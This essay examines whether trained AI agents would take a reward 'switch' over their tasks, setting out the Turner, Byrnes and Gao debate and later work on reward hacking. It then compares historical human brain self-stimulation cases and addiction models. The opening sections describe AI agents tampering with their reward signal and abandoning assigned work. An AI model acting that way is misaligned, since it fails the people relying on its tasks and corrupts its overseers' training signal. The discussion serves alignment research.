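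So far each agent has cared about one thing. Now give an agent a weight w on its own reward and a weight 1 − w on finished tasks. Work produces both, and is worth

w × 10 + (1 − w) × 10 = 10

The switch produces only reward, and is worth

w × 100 + (1 − w) × 0 = 100w

The agent takes the switch once w exceeds 0.1, so it can care almost nine times as much about its tasks as about its reward and still abandon the tasks. More generally, if the switch gives k times as much reward as work does, the threshold is 1/k. Even an agent that put slightly more than 1% of the weight on reward would take a switch a hundred times as rewarding as work.

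The calculation assumes that the agent values the tenth unit of reward as much as the first. If it values reward by its square root instead, the switch is worth only 3.2 times as much to it as the reward from work, and the threshold rises to about 0.32. If finished tasks also have diminishing returns, the agent may divide its time, as a person might who goes to work every day and presses a button every evening. With the square root applied to both its average reward and its average output of tasks, the agent starts to use the switch when w passes 0.1, but it spends only 29% of its time on the switch at w = 0.2 and about 58% at w = 0.3.

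### Turner's claim about what reward does

How large w is in a real agent depends on how learning from reward changes the agent. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) is the best-known argument that w should be small. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without reward, and he doesn't expect training to produce many such agents.

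Turner's main example is a person eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers a reward signal, and the brain strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, such as the thought that the shop is nearby or that seeing friends will be fun. It strengthens a thought about reward only if the person was having one. Turner then imagines somebody training a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, which strengthens the robot's routines for noticing rubbish and picking it up. Later the robot learns what the button does. If it pressed the button itself, it would become more inclined to press it again, but a robot that wants rubbish in bins has no reason to do so.

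One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for reproductive success and still produced people who mostly pursue other things. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as for getting reward. He also rejects the appeal to theorems that guarantee an optimal policy, because they assume a learner that eventually tries everything. If they applied to people, anyone who would find cocaine extremely rewarding would eventually travel across the world to get it.

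Turner uses this to explain why most people do not wirehead. They learn to care about particular things, such as dogs, before they have any chance to alter their reward, and becoming someone who wireheads would be bad by those values. Turner accepts that this explanation applies only to people who can foresee the change. If an AI might hit its reward button by chance early in training, he advises keeping the button away until the AI can model the effects of pressing it. A footnote gives equivalent advice about cocaine and children in cribs.

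Turner puts w above zero. He thinks most people, unless they were very hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. He also expects intelligent agents to have secondary, weaker values about reward, and by the threshold calculation, weaker values may be enough. One could argue in his defense that pleasure has steeply diminishing returns, or that people refuse to trade some commitments at any price. Both arguments are plausible, but they depend on how people behave when the offer is very good, which an essay can't settle.

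### Byrnes on weak and strong drives

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, distinguishes between weak and strong wireheading drives. An agent with the weak drive wants a higher reward signal, all else being equal, while an agent with the strong drive would do anything to get it. He roughly equates the human version with the desire to feel good, and thinks that nearly everyone has the weak drive and hardly anyone has the strong one.

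Byrnes bases this on how wanting develops. To want reward, an agent first needs a concept of reward, or of feeling good, and learning then has to attach value to that concept. He thinks a strong drive is very easy to avoid, because learning only needs to have attached value to anything else at some point, while a weak drive seems hard to avoid. But "anything to get it" is an extreme standard for a strong drive. The agent with w = 0.2 would give up the switch for enough finished tasks, so its drive is weak in Byrnes's sense, yet it still takes the switch when the alternative is its ordinary job.

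Byrnes also thinks that brains judge a plan by the values they have already learned, even when these disagree with what the person expects to feel. He has never taken cocaine, and although he knows it would give him very intense feelings, he feels almost nothing when he imagines taking it. This is because the part of the brain that assigns value responds strongly to experience but hardly responds to hearsay, which is also why people become addicted by using cocaine and not by reading about it.

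If he is right, a single try could reverse a decision. An agent with w = 0.05 values the switch at 5 and work at 10. If one step at the switch raised w to 0.15, the agent would then value the switch at 15 and stay there. An ignorant agent, in Everitt and colleagues' sense, expects to lose half a point from a single try, because it gives up 1 for one step and gets 0.05 × 10 in return. A realistic agent sees that it would never go back to work, so it expects to lose 5 by its present goals. It would be willing to give up almost that much to keep the switch out of reach.

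### Gao's reply

Leo Gao, another alignment researcher, answered Turner in September 2022. He agreed that training doesn't normally produce agents whose goal is reward, and argued that an agent that is part of the physical world can't have "reward" as its goal at all. The computer contains only physical parts, such as registers, wiring and transistors. An agent can want a particular register to hold a large number, just as it can want a clean room, and both goals are about physical things.

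Gao does not think this makes wireheading unlikely. Training reinforces behaviour that earns high reward, whatever goal produced it, and the behaviour that earns the most bypasses the task by tampering with the reward. A powerful enough training algorithm will tend to find that behaviour. The likelihood depends on how powerful the algorithm is, how easily the agent can tamper, and which kinds of behaviour the algorithm tends to find first. So an agent could wirehead because training made it value a certain memory register, without wanting reward as such.

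He applies the same reasoning to people. The reward circuit trains the rest of the brain, which is the part a person identifies with. She can know that an electrode would produce enormous reward, but her reward circuit can't learn this until the electrode is in place. The circuit then retrains the rest of her brain to want to keep the electrode. Addiction, on this view, happens when a person fails to foresee what a drug will do and takes it, and her reward circuit then retrains the rest of her brain to want the drug.

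Turner said he agreed with Gao's explanation of why people don't want to wirehead. Both expect people who haven't tried wireheading to refuse it, and both recognise that trying it could change what people want. They disagree about artificial agents, largely about whether training is likely to lead an agent to tamper with its reward before it knows enough to avoid doing so.

### The argument since then

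In a 2024 discussion of when reward is the target, the writer Gwern made a different argument against Turner's claim, using an example with two levers. A simple network learns by trial and error that the left lever gives a reward. If the experimenter then stops the training and moves the reward to the right lever, the network keeps choosing left. A second network is trained with a memory and can see its past rewards. After the same change, it picks the wrong lever perhaps five times and then switches, with no further training. The same kind of training has therefore produced a system that looks for reward by itself. Gwern concludes that reward is the target for a broad range of systems, including people and language models.

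The example shows that a trained system can pursue reward flexibly. But pulling the rewarded lever is also the task, so the network never has to choose between the task and the reward, and Turner defines a reward optimiser by that choice. A contributor to the same discussion who had researched dopamine argued that people do pursue reward but are bad at it. On this view, someone may refuse a machine that offers a life of perfect experiences because the thought of her family's grief is so vivid that it outweighs many fainter thoughts of pleasure. This explains the refusals just as well as Turner's theory does, but it implies that someone who weighed the options more calmly and carefully would accept.

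In 2023 Turner limited the essay to one family of training methods, in which the agent doesn't plan with a model of the world. In December 2025 he withdrew one of his arguments, that an agent learns its main goals before it knows what reward is, so reward arrives too late to become the main goal. He still thought this fit people, who value their friends long before they hear of a reward circuit. It doesn't fit language models, which have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. They have also read claims that clever AIs always want reward, and may come to act accordingly. For these reasons, and because he now thinks it would be easy to deliberately make a model prioritise reward, he considers direct pursuit of the reward signal more likely than he did in 2022.

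Turner has kept his main prediction that ordinary training will not produce a system that tampers with its reward signal and chooses reward without doing the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks. He doesn't count models that cheat on tests of their code as evidence against this, because they are finding unintended ways to do the task and leaving the signal alone. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* (2026) similarly distinguishes exploiting a faulty reward function during training from cheating on a task set in the prompt, though the two often occur together. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed Turner's essay favourably, later added that he thinks various forms of reward-seeking are very likely, though not true by definition. Researchers at OpenAI have since tried to measure reward-seeking by making a model choose between its grader's preferences and those of its user or developer.

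### Where evidence from people could help

Several of these disagreements depend on how often access to strong reward displaces the goals a person had before. If it happens to almost everybody, then either people put a large weight on reward or the switch is so strong that a small weight is enough. If it is rare, that supports Turner's picture, provided that the reward was strong. We can't tell how often it happens from a few striking cases without knowing how many other people had the same access. Partial displacement matters too, because an agent with diminishing returns would, for example, give up some of its evenings but keep its job.

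Byrnes and Gao also expect someone who knows the electrode or the drug only from other people's reports to be fairly indifferent to it, and to want it after trying it. A reward-maximising agent that believed the reports would want it already. But a first try also provides information. A woman who has always cared about pleasure may discover that the current is more pleasant than she had thought. If her values have changed, she should start to give up things that she would earlier have refused to trade for any amount of pleasure.

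Finally, a current-goal agent that foresees the change should resist it in advance, even if it has to give something up to do so. It might refuse the implant, ask the doctor to lock the dial, or hand the controls to a relative. A refusal by itself is weak evidence, since people also refuse brain surgery out of fear. It is much harder to explain without current-goal reasoning why a patient who has felt the stimulation and enjoyed it would still ask for a lower limit.

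Such resistance might not carry over to machines. In an essay on how common wireheading is likely to be, Brian Tomasik observes that animals that prefer fake reward to food or sex leave fewer descendants. He asks whether this selection is the only reason wireheading isn't widespread today, but isn't sure. If so, people refuse partly because evolution favored ancestors who did, and a newly built agent would not have gone through that selection.

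## Patients who controlled their own brain stimulation

Human self-stimulation grew out of work on rats. In the early 1950s the psychologist James Olds noticed that a rat kept returning to the place where it had received current through an electrode in its brain. As Pallikaras and Shizgal recount in *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* (2022), the experimenters quickly built a device that let the rat trigger the current itself, and the rat worked energetically and persistently to do so. Olds and Milner published the result in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954). An X-ray suggested that the tip of the first rat's electrode was in or near the septal area, which is near the midline of the forebrain.

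The electrode's position strongly affects how fast a rat presses and whether it ever stops. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, gave rats a pedal that delivered up to half a second of current per press. When the pedal did nothing, a rat stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour and no more than about five times an hour after that. Rats with an electrode at the back of the hypothalamus often pressed about 5,000 times an hour, while those with an electrode at the front of the forebrain pressed about 200 times an hour. One rat with a hypothalamic electrode pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. A rat with a septal electrode pressed 1,000 times an hour when it had the pedal for one hour a day, but only 1,000 times in 24 hours when it had the pedal all day. Olds interpreted this as genuine satiation, which he did not see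 in the rats with hypothalamic electrodes.

When they had to cross an electrified grid to reach the next pedal, some of these rats, though well fed, put up with more painful shocks for brain stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without eating did for food. But the well-known finding that rats will starve themselves for stimulation depends partly on how the experimenter schedules their meals. Furlanetti, Döbrössy and colleagues (2015), in *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation*, point out that the early experiments used a complicated design with periods of food deprivation, and that later researchers got similar results when they replaced the stimulation with other new and stressful signals.

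Furlanetti and colleagues stimulated the medial forebrain bundle of 12 rats continuously for three to six weeks, with food always available. The rats ate about a quarter less for up to 20 days and lost 4 to 6% of their weight, then regained it while the current was still on. They had no pedal, so the experiment can't show what they would have chosen. In another experiment, rats that could choose between stimulation and sugar pellets either preferred the sugar or had no preference, depending on the pulse frequency and the amount of sugar.

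### Robert Heath's patients

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, stimulated what he called the septal region in dozens of people. According to *Bilateral cortical representation of orgasmic ecstasy localized by depth electrodes*, his septal region included several neighbouring structures, such as parts of the ventral striatum, which contains the nucleus accumbens. In 1964 he reported that stimulation there had caused some degree of sexual arousal in 54 patients, but no orgasms. Reports of patients who controlled the stimulation themselves are much rarer.

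Heath described two such patients in *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), and the physiologist José Delgado retold both cases in *Toward a Psychocivilized Society*. One man had narcolepsy, a disorder that makes people fall asleep during the day. He had a small stimulator with buttons for several points in his brain, and for 17 weeks a counter recorded how often he pressed each one. He most often pressed a button for the septal region. He said that it made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he could never reach one and often became impatient and anxious. Pressing it also greatly relieved his narcolepsy.

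So this man had at least two reasons to press, and one of them was medical. Heath concluded that patients will stimulate some regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. The man's case somewhat supports goal preservation, because he had the button for months and it helped him stay awake, which is presumably what he wanted from his treatment. We would need to know how he spent his waking hours to be confident of this. The other man, who had epilepsy, also enjoyed septal stimulation and pressed that button most often, but we can infer very little from this about what else he cared about.

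Heath's group published a third case in *Science* in the same year. *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"* (Koivuniemi and Otto, 2014) describes how the researchers implanted electrodes in eight structures in the brain of a 35-year-old man with schizophrenia, labelled the electrodes "rewarding" or "aversive", and gave him a lever and a button. They then kept changing which electrode each control activated and how strong the current was. The experiment tested whether a person's pressing follows the current as a rat's does, but not what he would do with a reward he could rely on.

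Patient B-19, the most notorious of Heath's cases, was a 24-year-old gay man with temporal lobe epilepsy who had been hospitalized repeatedly for suicidal depression. proto.life's *the shocking thing about the brain* (2018) quotes Heath's interest in "the possibility of altering" the man's sexual orientation by stimulating pleasure sites. Accounts differ on when this aim arose. The Tulane Hullabaloo's *Tulane Medical School's controversial history of gay conversion therapy* presents the surgery as an attempt at conversion, while Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* says Heath implanted the electrodes for non-sexual reasons and then decided to test conversion. The aim was unethical either way, because being gay is not an illness. Mind Hacks calls the man consenting, but a suicidal hospital patient was in a weak position to refuse.

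*Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* (Moan and Heath, 1972) reports that stimulation left B-19 euphoric, relaxed, confident and sexually motivated. He protested when the researchers disconnected him from the device. They then tried to attach these feelings to women. He watched a pornographic film during stimulation, and the researchers later hired a 21-year-old sex worker to be with him after a session. According to the Genetic Literacy Project, Heath claimed that B-19 remained heterosexual afterwards and had a ten-month affair with a married woman, but later writers have questioned this.

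If Heath was right, B-19 is the clearest example of redirection in this literature. The patient received a strong reward while attending to something that had not attracted him before, and he remained attracted to it after the stimulation stopped, as one would expect from an artificial teaching signal. But the evidence for the lasting change is Heath's own report, and Heath had set out to produce that change. B-19 also had a reason to tell the researchers what they wanted to hear, because they decided whether he got the stimulator back. Even on Heath's account, the researchers picked the new goal, so the case is little evidence of how an agent's reward would drift if the agent controlled it.

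Critics have faulted the whole Tulane programme. *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program* (Baumeister, 2000) reviews its history, with particular attention to its ethics. Baumeister notes that nearly all published accounts praised the work for almost twenty years, and that sharp public criticism began only in the early 1970s. The New York Review of Books draws on his review in discussing Heath's early study of 19 people with schizophrenia. Heath rated 13 of them as markedly or significantly improved, but other psychiatrists objected that he had no adequate control group and might have misplaced the electrodes. Two of the subjects died of brain abscesses after the implantation.

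Consent was another failing. Koivuniemi and Otto note that the *Science* paper never states that the man with the lever and button agreed to the experiment or understood its purpose. They class it as mind control, by which they mean deliberately changing someone's behaviour through brain stimulation without consent. The Independent's *The man who fried gay people's brains* describes how Heath also tested drugs on prisoners.

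These criticisms weaken some of the evidence more than the rest. A counter can record button presses correctly even in an unethical study. Accepting Heath's claims about where the current went, how patients felt and whether they changed permanently requires much more trust in his judgment, which he hasn't earned.

### A pain patient with a dial

The most serious case arose when doctors were treating pain rather than studying reward. In *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation*, Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues (1986) describe a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in the right thalamus, in a nucleus that relays sensation from the body to the cortex. Rats press a lever faster for stimulation at some other sites. The woman could set the strength of the current with a dial.

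Soon after the operation she noticed that the current also produced erotic sensations. They were strongest when she ran it continuously at 75% of the maximum and added frequent short bursts at full strength, though the bursts never led to orgasm. At the height of her use she stimulated herself all day and neglected her family and personal hygiene. She developed a chronic ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial. She often tampered with the device to try to increase the current, and she kept using it despite several episodes of abnormally fast heart rhythm.

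At times she begged others to limit her access to the stimulator, but each time she demanded it back after a short break. In the last two years the report covers, her compulsive use came with frequent attacks of anxiety, a sense of being detached from herself, periods of excessive water drinking and, in the paper's words as quoted by Mind Hacks, "virtually complete inactivity".

Her behaviour matches the predicted collapse into idleness more closely than any other published case. It also matches the claim that a reward without a ceiling always leaves something to aim for, since she tried to get past the device's maximum. But she was anxious, and the sensations she pursued kept stopping short of orgasm, so she doesn't resemble the contented machine that has everything it wants.

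Some of her inactivity may have been physical. Portenoy and colleagues found that while the current was on, the left side of her body became weak and lost sensation. Her verbal abilities declined, though her handling of visual and spatial information improved, and her levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, rose. Someone who spends all day in that state will do less, even if she wants to do more. They conclude that the case establishes a potential for addiction to deep brain stimulation, which seems fair, but the case doesn't show how much of her inactivity came from losing interest in ordinary life and how much from losing the ability to lead it. An artificial agent that raised a reward value in its memory would not have this physical weakness.

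Her pleas for others to take control are the part of the case that is hardest to explain with a simple theory of reward-seeking. An agent that guards its supply of reward has no reason to let others control it. A very patient agent might accept a limit because a heart problem could end its reward for good, but it would then keep to the limit. She seems instead to have judged her future by the goals that the stimulation was displacing, as a current-goal agent would. She had felt the stimulation many times by then, so she can't have been underestimating its appeal.

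The plan failed because the person who wanted the limit could later demand its removal. Her demands may have come from craving, which is the more obvious explanation, or from pain, since the stimulator was there to treat her chronic pain and a break from it may well have brought the pain back. To find out which, someone would have had to offer her equally good pain relief without the erotic sensations. The case still shows that a person can keep some of her earlier goals strongly enough to act on them and lose almost everything those goals were about.

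### Other cases and the three outcomes

A man with Parkinson's disease may have had a milder version of the same problem. Mind Hacks mentions a 2005 report of a patient with an electrode in his right subthalamic nucleus who discovered that switching the device on and off gave him a "morphine-like" sensation, and grew quite fond of it. *Self-stimulatory behavior associated with deep brain stimulation in Parkinson's disease* (Morgan, 2006) uses the same phrase for stimulation of the same target. Both reports probably describe the same patient. A paper in an early 2006 journal issue could easily have appeared online in 2005, and it would be surprising if two independent reports of such a rare case used the same words.

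According to this description, he liked the switching, not a higher setting. A doctor who checked only the strength of his current might have found nothing unusual. Morgan suggests that the current may also have affected neighbouring pathways involved in emotion and reward, which would make the pleasant feeling a side effect of a device meant for movement.

Doctors have also unexpectedly produced good feelings by stimulating other sites, including the locus coeruleus complex, a group of cells in the brainstem. Patients described feeling cheerful, alert or relaxed. Some people whose stimulators felt rewarding used them compulsively, running them all day or at maximum strength, in some cases until they had convulsions. A patient who does this is not protecting his future access to the stimulation, though he may not have known that a convulsion was coming.

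| Patient | Site of the electrode | Use of the control | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man with narcolepsy, 1963 | Septal region and other points | Pressed for 17 weeks; stayed awake better | Leans towards goal preservation |
| Man with epilepsy, 1963 | Septal region and other points | Pressed the septal button most | Unclear |
| Man with schizophrenia, 1963 | Eight structures | Worked controls that the researchers kept changing | Unclear |
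| B-19, 1972 | Septal region | Protested at disconnection | Redirection, if Heath's account is true |
| Woman with chronic pain, 1986 | Right thalamus | Used it all day; asked for limits, then demanded it back | Collapse into idleness |
| Man with Parkinson's disease, 2006 | Right subthalamic nucleus | Switched it on and off for the sensation | Unclear |

Most of the unclear cases are unclear because the patient had little chance to show any of the three outcomes. For example, a man who has a button for only an afternoon in a laboratory can't show whether he would neglect his family for it. Only the man with narcolepsy and the woman with chronic pain certainly had a control for months or years, and they had opposite outcomes. They differed in character, but their devices also differed. He pressed a button each time he wanted stimulation, while she could leave the current running and turn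 it up. The rewarding button also relieved his narcolepsy, so pressing it was partly a way of getting on with his life.

### Why nobody can compute a rate

A patient who stimulates herself for pleasure every evening and still goes to work in the morning is unlikely to become the subject of a case report. The published cases therefore over-represent patients whose goals collapsed and include few whose goals stayed intact.

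*Emerging neuromodulation treatments for opioid and stimulant use disorders* puts the number of DBS operations in the United States at more than 5,500 a year, or about 55,000 in a decade at that pace. This is an upper bound on the number of people with similar access. The number of patients is smaller because some have more than one operation. Most patients have movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease or tremor, and their surgeons target sites that affect movement. Many can switch their device on or off, and some can change the strength within a range that a clinician has set. Very few could, like the woman with the dial, run a current that felt rewarding at up to the maximum the hardware allowed.

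Suppose there are five good published cases of compulsive use, though the number depends on how strictly one defines "compulsive". The estimated rate of compulsive use then varies greatly with assumptions that nobody has checked. The fractions below are invented to show how much those assumptions matter.

| Who counts as having had the chance | Number of people | Rate with 5 cases |
|---|---|---|
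| Everyone in a decade of US operations | 55,000 | 0.009% |
| The one in ten who could raise their own current | 5,500 | 0.09% |
| The one in twenty of those whose current felt rewarding | 275 | 1.8% |
| The same 275, if doctors publish only one case in ten | 275 | 18%, from 50 cases |

Compulsive use would be very rare at the first rate but a common result of giving patients control at the last. The five cases also come from several countries and decades, so they don't match the population behind the 55,000 operations. A more accurate count of operations wouldn't help much, because we mostly don't know which patients could raise the current and how it felt to them.

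*History of SCS and patient-focused innovations* (Fishman, Hatheway and colleagues, 2026) traces the development of spinal cord stimulators, which treat pain. Until the late 1970s, many of these drew power from a transmitter that the patient wore, and its settings could be changed without surgery. Fully implanted devices with their own batteries arrived in the early 1980s, and one manufacturer introduced a programmer for patients in 1995. People with spinal stimulators have long adjusted their own current, but their electrodes lie along the spinal cord, not in the reward circuit. Including them in an estimate of how often patients use self-stimulation compulsively would therefore make the rate misleadingly low.

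Patients with electrodes in the septal region would make a fairer comparison group. *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders* describes two series of people who had septal stimulation for severe pain. In one, all six patients tolerated it well, but only one got satisfactory relief. In the other, 12 of 19 got partial relief, and stronger current also produced well-being and relaxation. These series tested pain relief, and a patient whose doctor sets the current can't show whether people who control it themselves become compulsive. If all 25 had been free to turn up the current at home and none had become compulsive, that would be evidence against an inevitable collapse. By a standard rule of thumb, zero cases in 25 would make a true rate above about 12% unlikely.

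Doctors can also miss cases. A patient who enjoys an erotic side effect may not report it because she is embarrassed or expects her doctor to turn the current down. A doctor who does find out can narrow the permitted range the same day, ending the problem before it is serious enough to publish.

A counter like the one on the narcoleptic man's stimulator in the 1963 experiment would help. If clinics recorded presses for every patient who found the stimulation rewarding, along with the device's limits and some measure of work and family life, they could count the people who pressed moderately or stopped. They would have to include patients from the day of surgery, before anyone knew who would run into trouble.

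## Whether the stimulation gave pleasure or only the urge to repeat it

We could count every button press and still not know why a patient pressed. A woman who presses a hundred times a day may find the current blissful and prefer it to the rest of her life after comparing the two. If so, she is doing what theorists expect of a reward-maximising agent. But she may get little pleasure from it and still be unable to stop pressing. In that case the current has changed how she chooses, and we can infer much less from her behaviour about what an agent would do if it weighed its options accurately.

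### How wanting can outgrow liking

In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) review a theory they proposed in 1993 to explain why people keep seeking drugs they no longer much enjoy. In some people, repeated doses with breaks between them sensitise the dopamine system, so that the same dose releases more dopamine than it did at first. The change can last for years after the person stops taking the drug. In their view, dopamine drives wanting but doesn't produce liking. A sensitised person therefore wants the drug more and more, even if each dose feels no better than the first, or somewhat worse.

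A cue or a vivid thought triggers this kind of wanting. It differs from a considered desire, such as the desire to be a good parent, and a person can feel it strongly for something she has decided to give up. It also comes in bursts. Flight attendants who smoke typically don't crave cigarettes during a long flight until near the end, when they will soon be able to smoke. If the theory is right, a patient who carries a stimulator in her pocket is especially vulnerable to this wanting, because the cue is with her all day.

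The theory grew out of a failed prediction. In the 1980s most researchers, Berridge included, thought that dopamine produced pleasure. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human infants do, so he expected drugs that block dopamine to reduce the licking, but they had no effect on it. Later, rats that had lost 98 to 99% of the dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and the neighbouring dorsal striatum never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, but they still licked their lips normally when a sweet solution entered their mouths. They could also learn to dislike the taste, so the licking was not just a leftover reflex. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue and eat more food without showing any more liking for it.

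A rat's face is only indirect evidence of what it feels, whereas people with Parkinson's disease, who lose dopamine neurons, can describe their feelings. Robinson and Berridge report that these patients gave normal ratings to sugar and chocolate and vanilla milkshakes, even when apathetic about getting them. This is good evidence that ordinary pleasure can survive a large loss of dopamine. But milkshakes are a mild pleasure, and the ratings don't rule out some role for dopamine in the much stronger feelings that some stimulated patients described.

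The cocaine users who chose imperceptibly weak cocaine infusions over salt water seemed unaware of their preference. They said that both buttons were worthless and gave only salt water, and they often insisted that they were trying the two equally. The dose also had no detectable effect on their heart or circulation. In a similar study, opioid users worked for a low dose of morphine that they called a placebo, but not for a real placebo. So a drug can drive behaviour without the person noticing any effect, though this doesn't show that people feel nothing at their usual doses.

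The theory does not require liking to fall. In a study that followed drinkers for ten years, those who developed an alcohol problem came to want alcohol more, while their liking for it "remained high and stable". Critics have objected to the theory because people with addictions often still enjoy their drugs. Robinson and Berridge accept some of the blame for this misunderstanding, because a figure in their 1993 paper showed liking in decline.

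In the most extreme experiment, researchers stimulated part of the amygdala, which recruits the same wanting circuitry, whenever a rat encountered a metal rod that gave it mildly painful shocks. Rats normally avoid the rod after one or two touches, but the stimulated rats hovered over it, touched it repeatedly, and climbed over a barrier to reach it. When the researchers paired the same stimulation with sugar, rats pursued sugar and ignored cocaine, and when they paired it with cocaine, rats did the reverse. The stimulation redirected what the rats wanted, even toward a rod that gave them nothing pleasant.

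### What Heath's patients said

Heath's patients could report an effect, but their reports are hard to sort into wanting and liking. Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, notes that the sites people in the 1963 work stimulated most were not always the ones they found most pleasant. The number of presses is therefore a poor measure of enjoyment, even in people.

The man with narcolepsy called the septal current "good", which sounds like liking, but for both him and the woman with the dial, the sensations always stopped short of orgasm. A current that mostly produced wanting might feel like that, as though something better were always about to happen. The reports also fit real pleasure with a frustrating limit, and a mixture seems most likely. B-19's case is harder to explain if stimulation produces only wanting, because he was reportedly relaxed as well as euphoric,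 and people who feel a strong urge are not usually relaxed.

Berridge urges caution about all these reports because people asked to explain their choices sometimes construct a false explanation from what they think they ought to feel. A man who notices that he keeps pressing one button may conclude that he must like it.

Pressing without a pause doesn't prove that pleasure is absent either. In *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, Rømer Thomsen, Whybrow and Kringelbach (2015) describe ordinary rewards as passing from appetite to enjoyment to satiety, and mention suggestions that some drugs and some kinds of brain stimulation have little or no satiety phase. Someone could enjoy every press and never feel satisfied. They also describe a questionnaire, developed at Michigan for people with compulsions, that asks separately how much a person wants something and how much she enjoys it. It had not been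 tested on a large scale by 2015. Still, we would have learned far more from answers to questions like these, taken at several strengths of current and with the current secretly off, than we can from the word "good".

### A surplus that learning cannot cancel

Wanting could also outgrow liking because of faulty learning. Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, started from the temporal-difference formula and added a term D for the dopamine that a drug releases directly, however well the person had predicted the dose. In a slightly simplified form, the prediction error becomes

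δ = max(r + γV(s′) − V(s) + D, D)

Here max means the larger of the two quantities in the brackets, so δ can never fall below D.

Redish ran simulations with r = 1 and D = 0.025. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and the trial ends with the dose, so V(s′) is zero. The first dose gives δ = 1 − 0 + 0.025 = 1.025, and the learned value of the situation that led to it rises from 0 to about 0.10. By the 36th dose it has reached 1, which is all the reward the drug delivers. If the reward were food, δ would now be zero and the value would stop rising. With the drug, δ is still 0.025, so each further dose adds 0.0025.

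| Rewards received | Learned value of food (r = 1, D = 0) | Learned value of the drug (r = 1, D = 0.025) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 2.16 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 3.41 |

In this model, the max keeps the value from settling. If the drug only added D to the ordinary error, the value would settle at 1.025, because 1 − 1.025 + 0.025 = 0.

After 1,000 doses, Redish's agent will tend to choose the drug over food worth 3, although the drug still gives it a reward of only 1. This is a mistake, because the agent would get more reward by eating. An agent that leaves a task worth 10 for a switch worth 100, however, has judged the switch correctly by its own standard. Redish says that δ is not pleasure, and he compares learned value to wanting, not liking.

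He also thought it highly unlikely that values in a brain grow without bound. In another version of the simulation, each dose reduced the effectiveness of dopamine by 1%. The surplus then adds only a limited amount, however long the drug use lasts. With the numbers used here, the limit is 0.1 × 0.025 × 100 = 0.25.

### Testing the model

If cocaine keeps δ above zero, as the model assumes, a rat should learn about a second cue even when the first already predicts the drug. Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this in 2007 with rats that gave themselves cocaine. Contrary to the prediction, the first cue blocked learning about the second.

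The behaviour of rats in a later experiment, by Marks and colleagues in 2010, also went against the model. As Redish recounts, they trained rats to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. In his model, the remaining lever should still gain value, because even a smaller dose than expected produces a positive error.

Redish thinks research on nicotine still partly supports his theory. In *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014) gave 134 rats either food or nicotine, with one cue for ten days and then with a second cue for four more. Afterwards the rats could press a lever that turned on the second cue. Rats trained with food made 69% of their presses on that lever if nothing had blocked the cue, and 59% if the first cue had already predicted the food. For nicotine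 the figures were 55% and 57%, so there was no sign of blocking.

But neither nicotine figure was reliably above 50%, the level expected of a rat that had learned nothing. If rats don't learn about a cue even when nothing blocks it, the experiment can't show whether blocking has occurred. The better evidence comes from only seven rats, those that had responded most to the first nicotine cue. They made 74% of their presses for the second cue. Redish describes this result as exactly what his model predicted, which seems to overstate the evidence.

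Cocaine may have been the wrong drug for the test because, as Jaffe and colleagues point out, it tends to inhibit the firing of dopamine neurons, so it may not produce the brief burst that acts as a teaching signal. Direct stimulation does produce one. Keiflin and Janak (2015), in *Dopamine Prediction Errors in Reward Learning and Addiction*, explain that the light in Steinberg's experiment overcame blocking when it came with the reward but not when it came between trials. They also report that rodents came to prefer a compartment where they had received bursts of stimulation, but not one where the stimulation was steady.

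So the failure with cocaine doesn't settle what happens when a patient presses a button. The current arrives just after the press, much as the light arrived with the reward, and if it excites dopamine neurons, it could create the surplus Redish described. But an electrode also excites many other fibres, so we can't assume its effect matches that of a burst of light aimed at one type of cell.

*Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids* (2025) still treats a persistently positive prediction error as a leading explanation of why drug cues cause craving, though in this version the response to the cues approaches a maximum. *Rethinking computational models of addiction* (2025), however, suggests that current computational models of addiction may be "fundamentally misaligned with the lived phenomenon". That criticism has some merit here, because neither r nor δ represents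 how anything feels.

### Escape from distress

A person might also keep pressing because stopping feels terrible. In 1974, Richard Solomon and John Corbit proposed the opponent-process theory, in which a drug first causes a pleasant reaction and the body then produces an unpleasant one that brings mood back towards normal. With repetition, the pleasant reaction stays the same, while the unpleasant one grows stronger and lasts longer. George Koob and colleagues later linked the pleasant reaction to dopamine and opioids, and the unpleasant one mainly to a stress chemical called corticotropin-releasing factor.

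As an invented example, suppose the pleasant reaction to a drug raises the user's mood by 10 points and the opposing reaction at first lowers it by 2. Her mood is 8 on the drug and −2 for a while afterwards. Months later the opposing reaction lowers her mood by 9, so it is 1 on the drug and −9 without it. A dose now gives her almost no pleasure, which is how the theory explains tolerance, but it still improves her mood by 10 points. Each dose is a reasonable choice given how she feels just before it, even though she would have been better off never starting.

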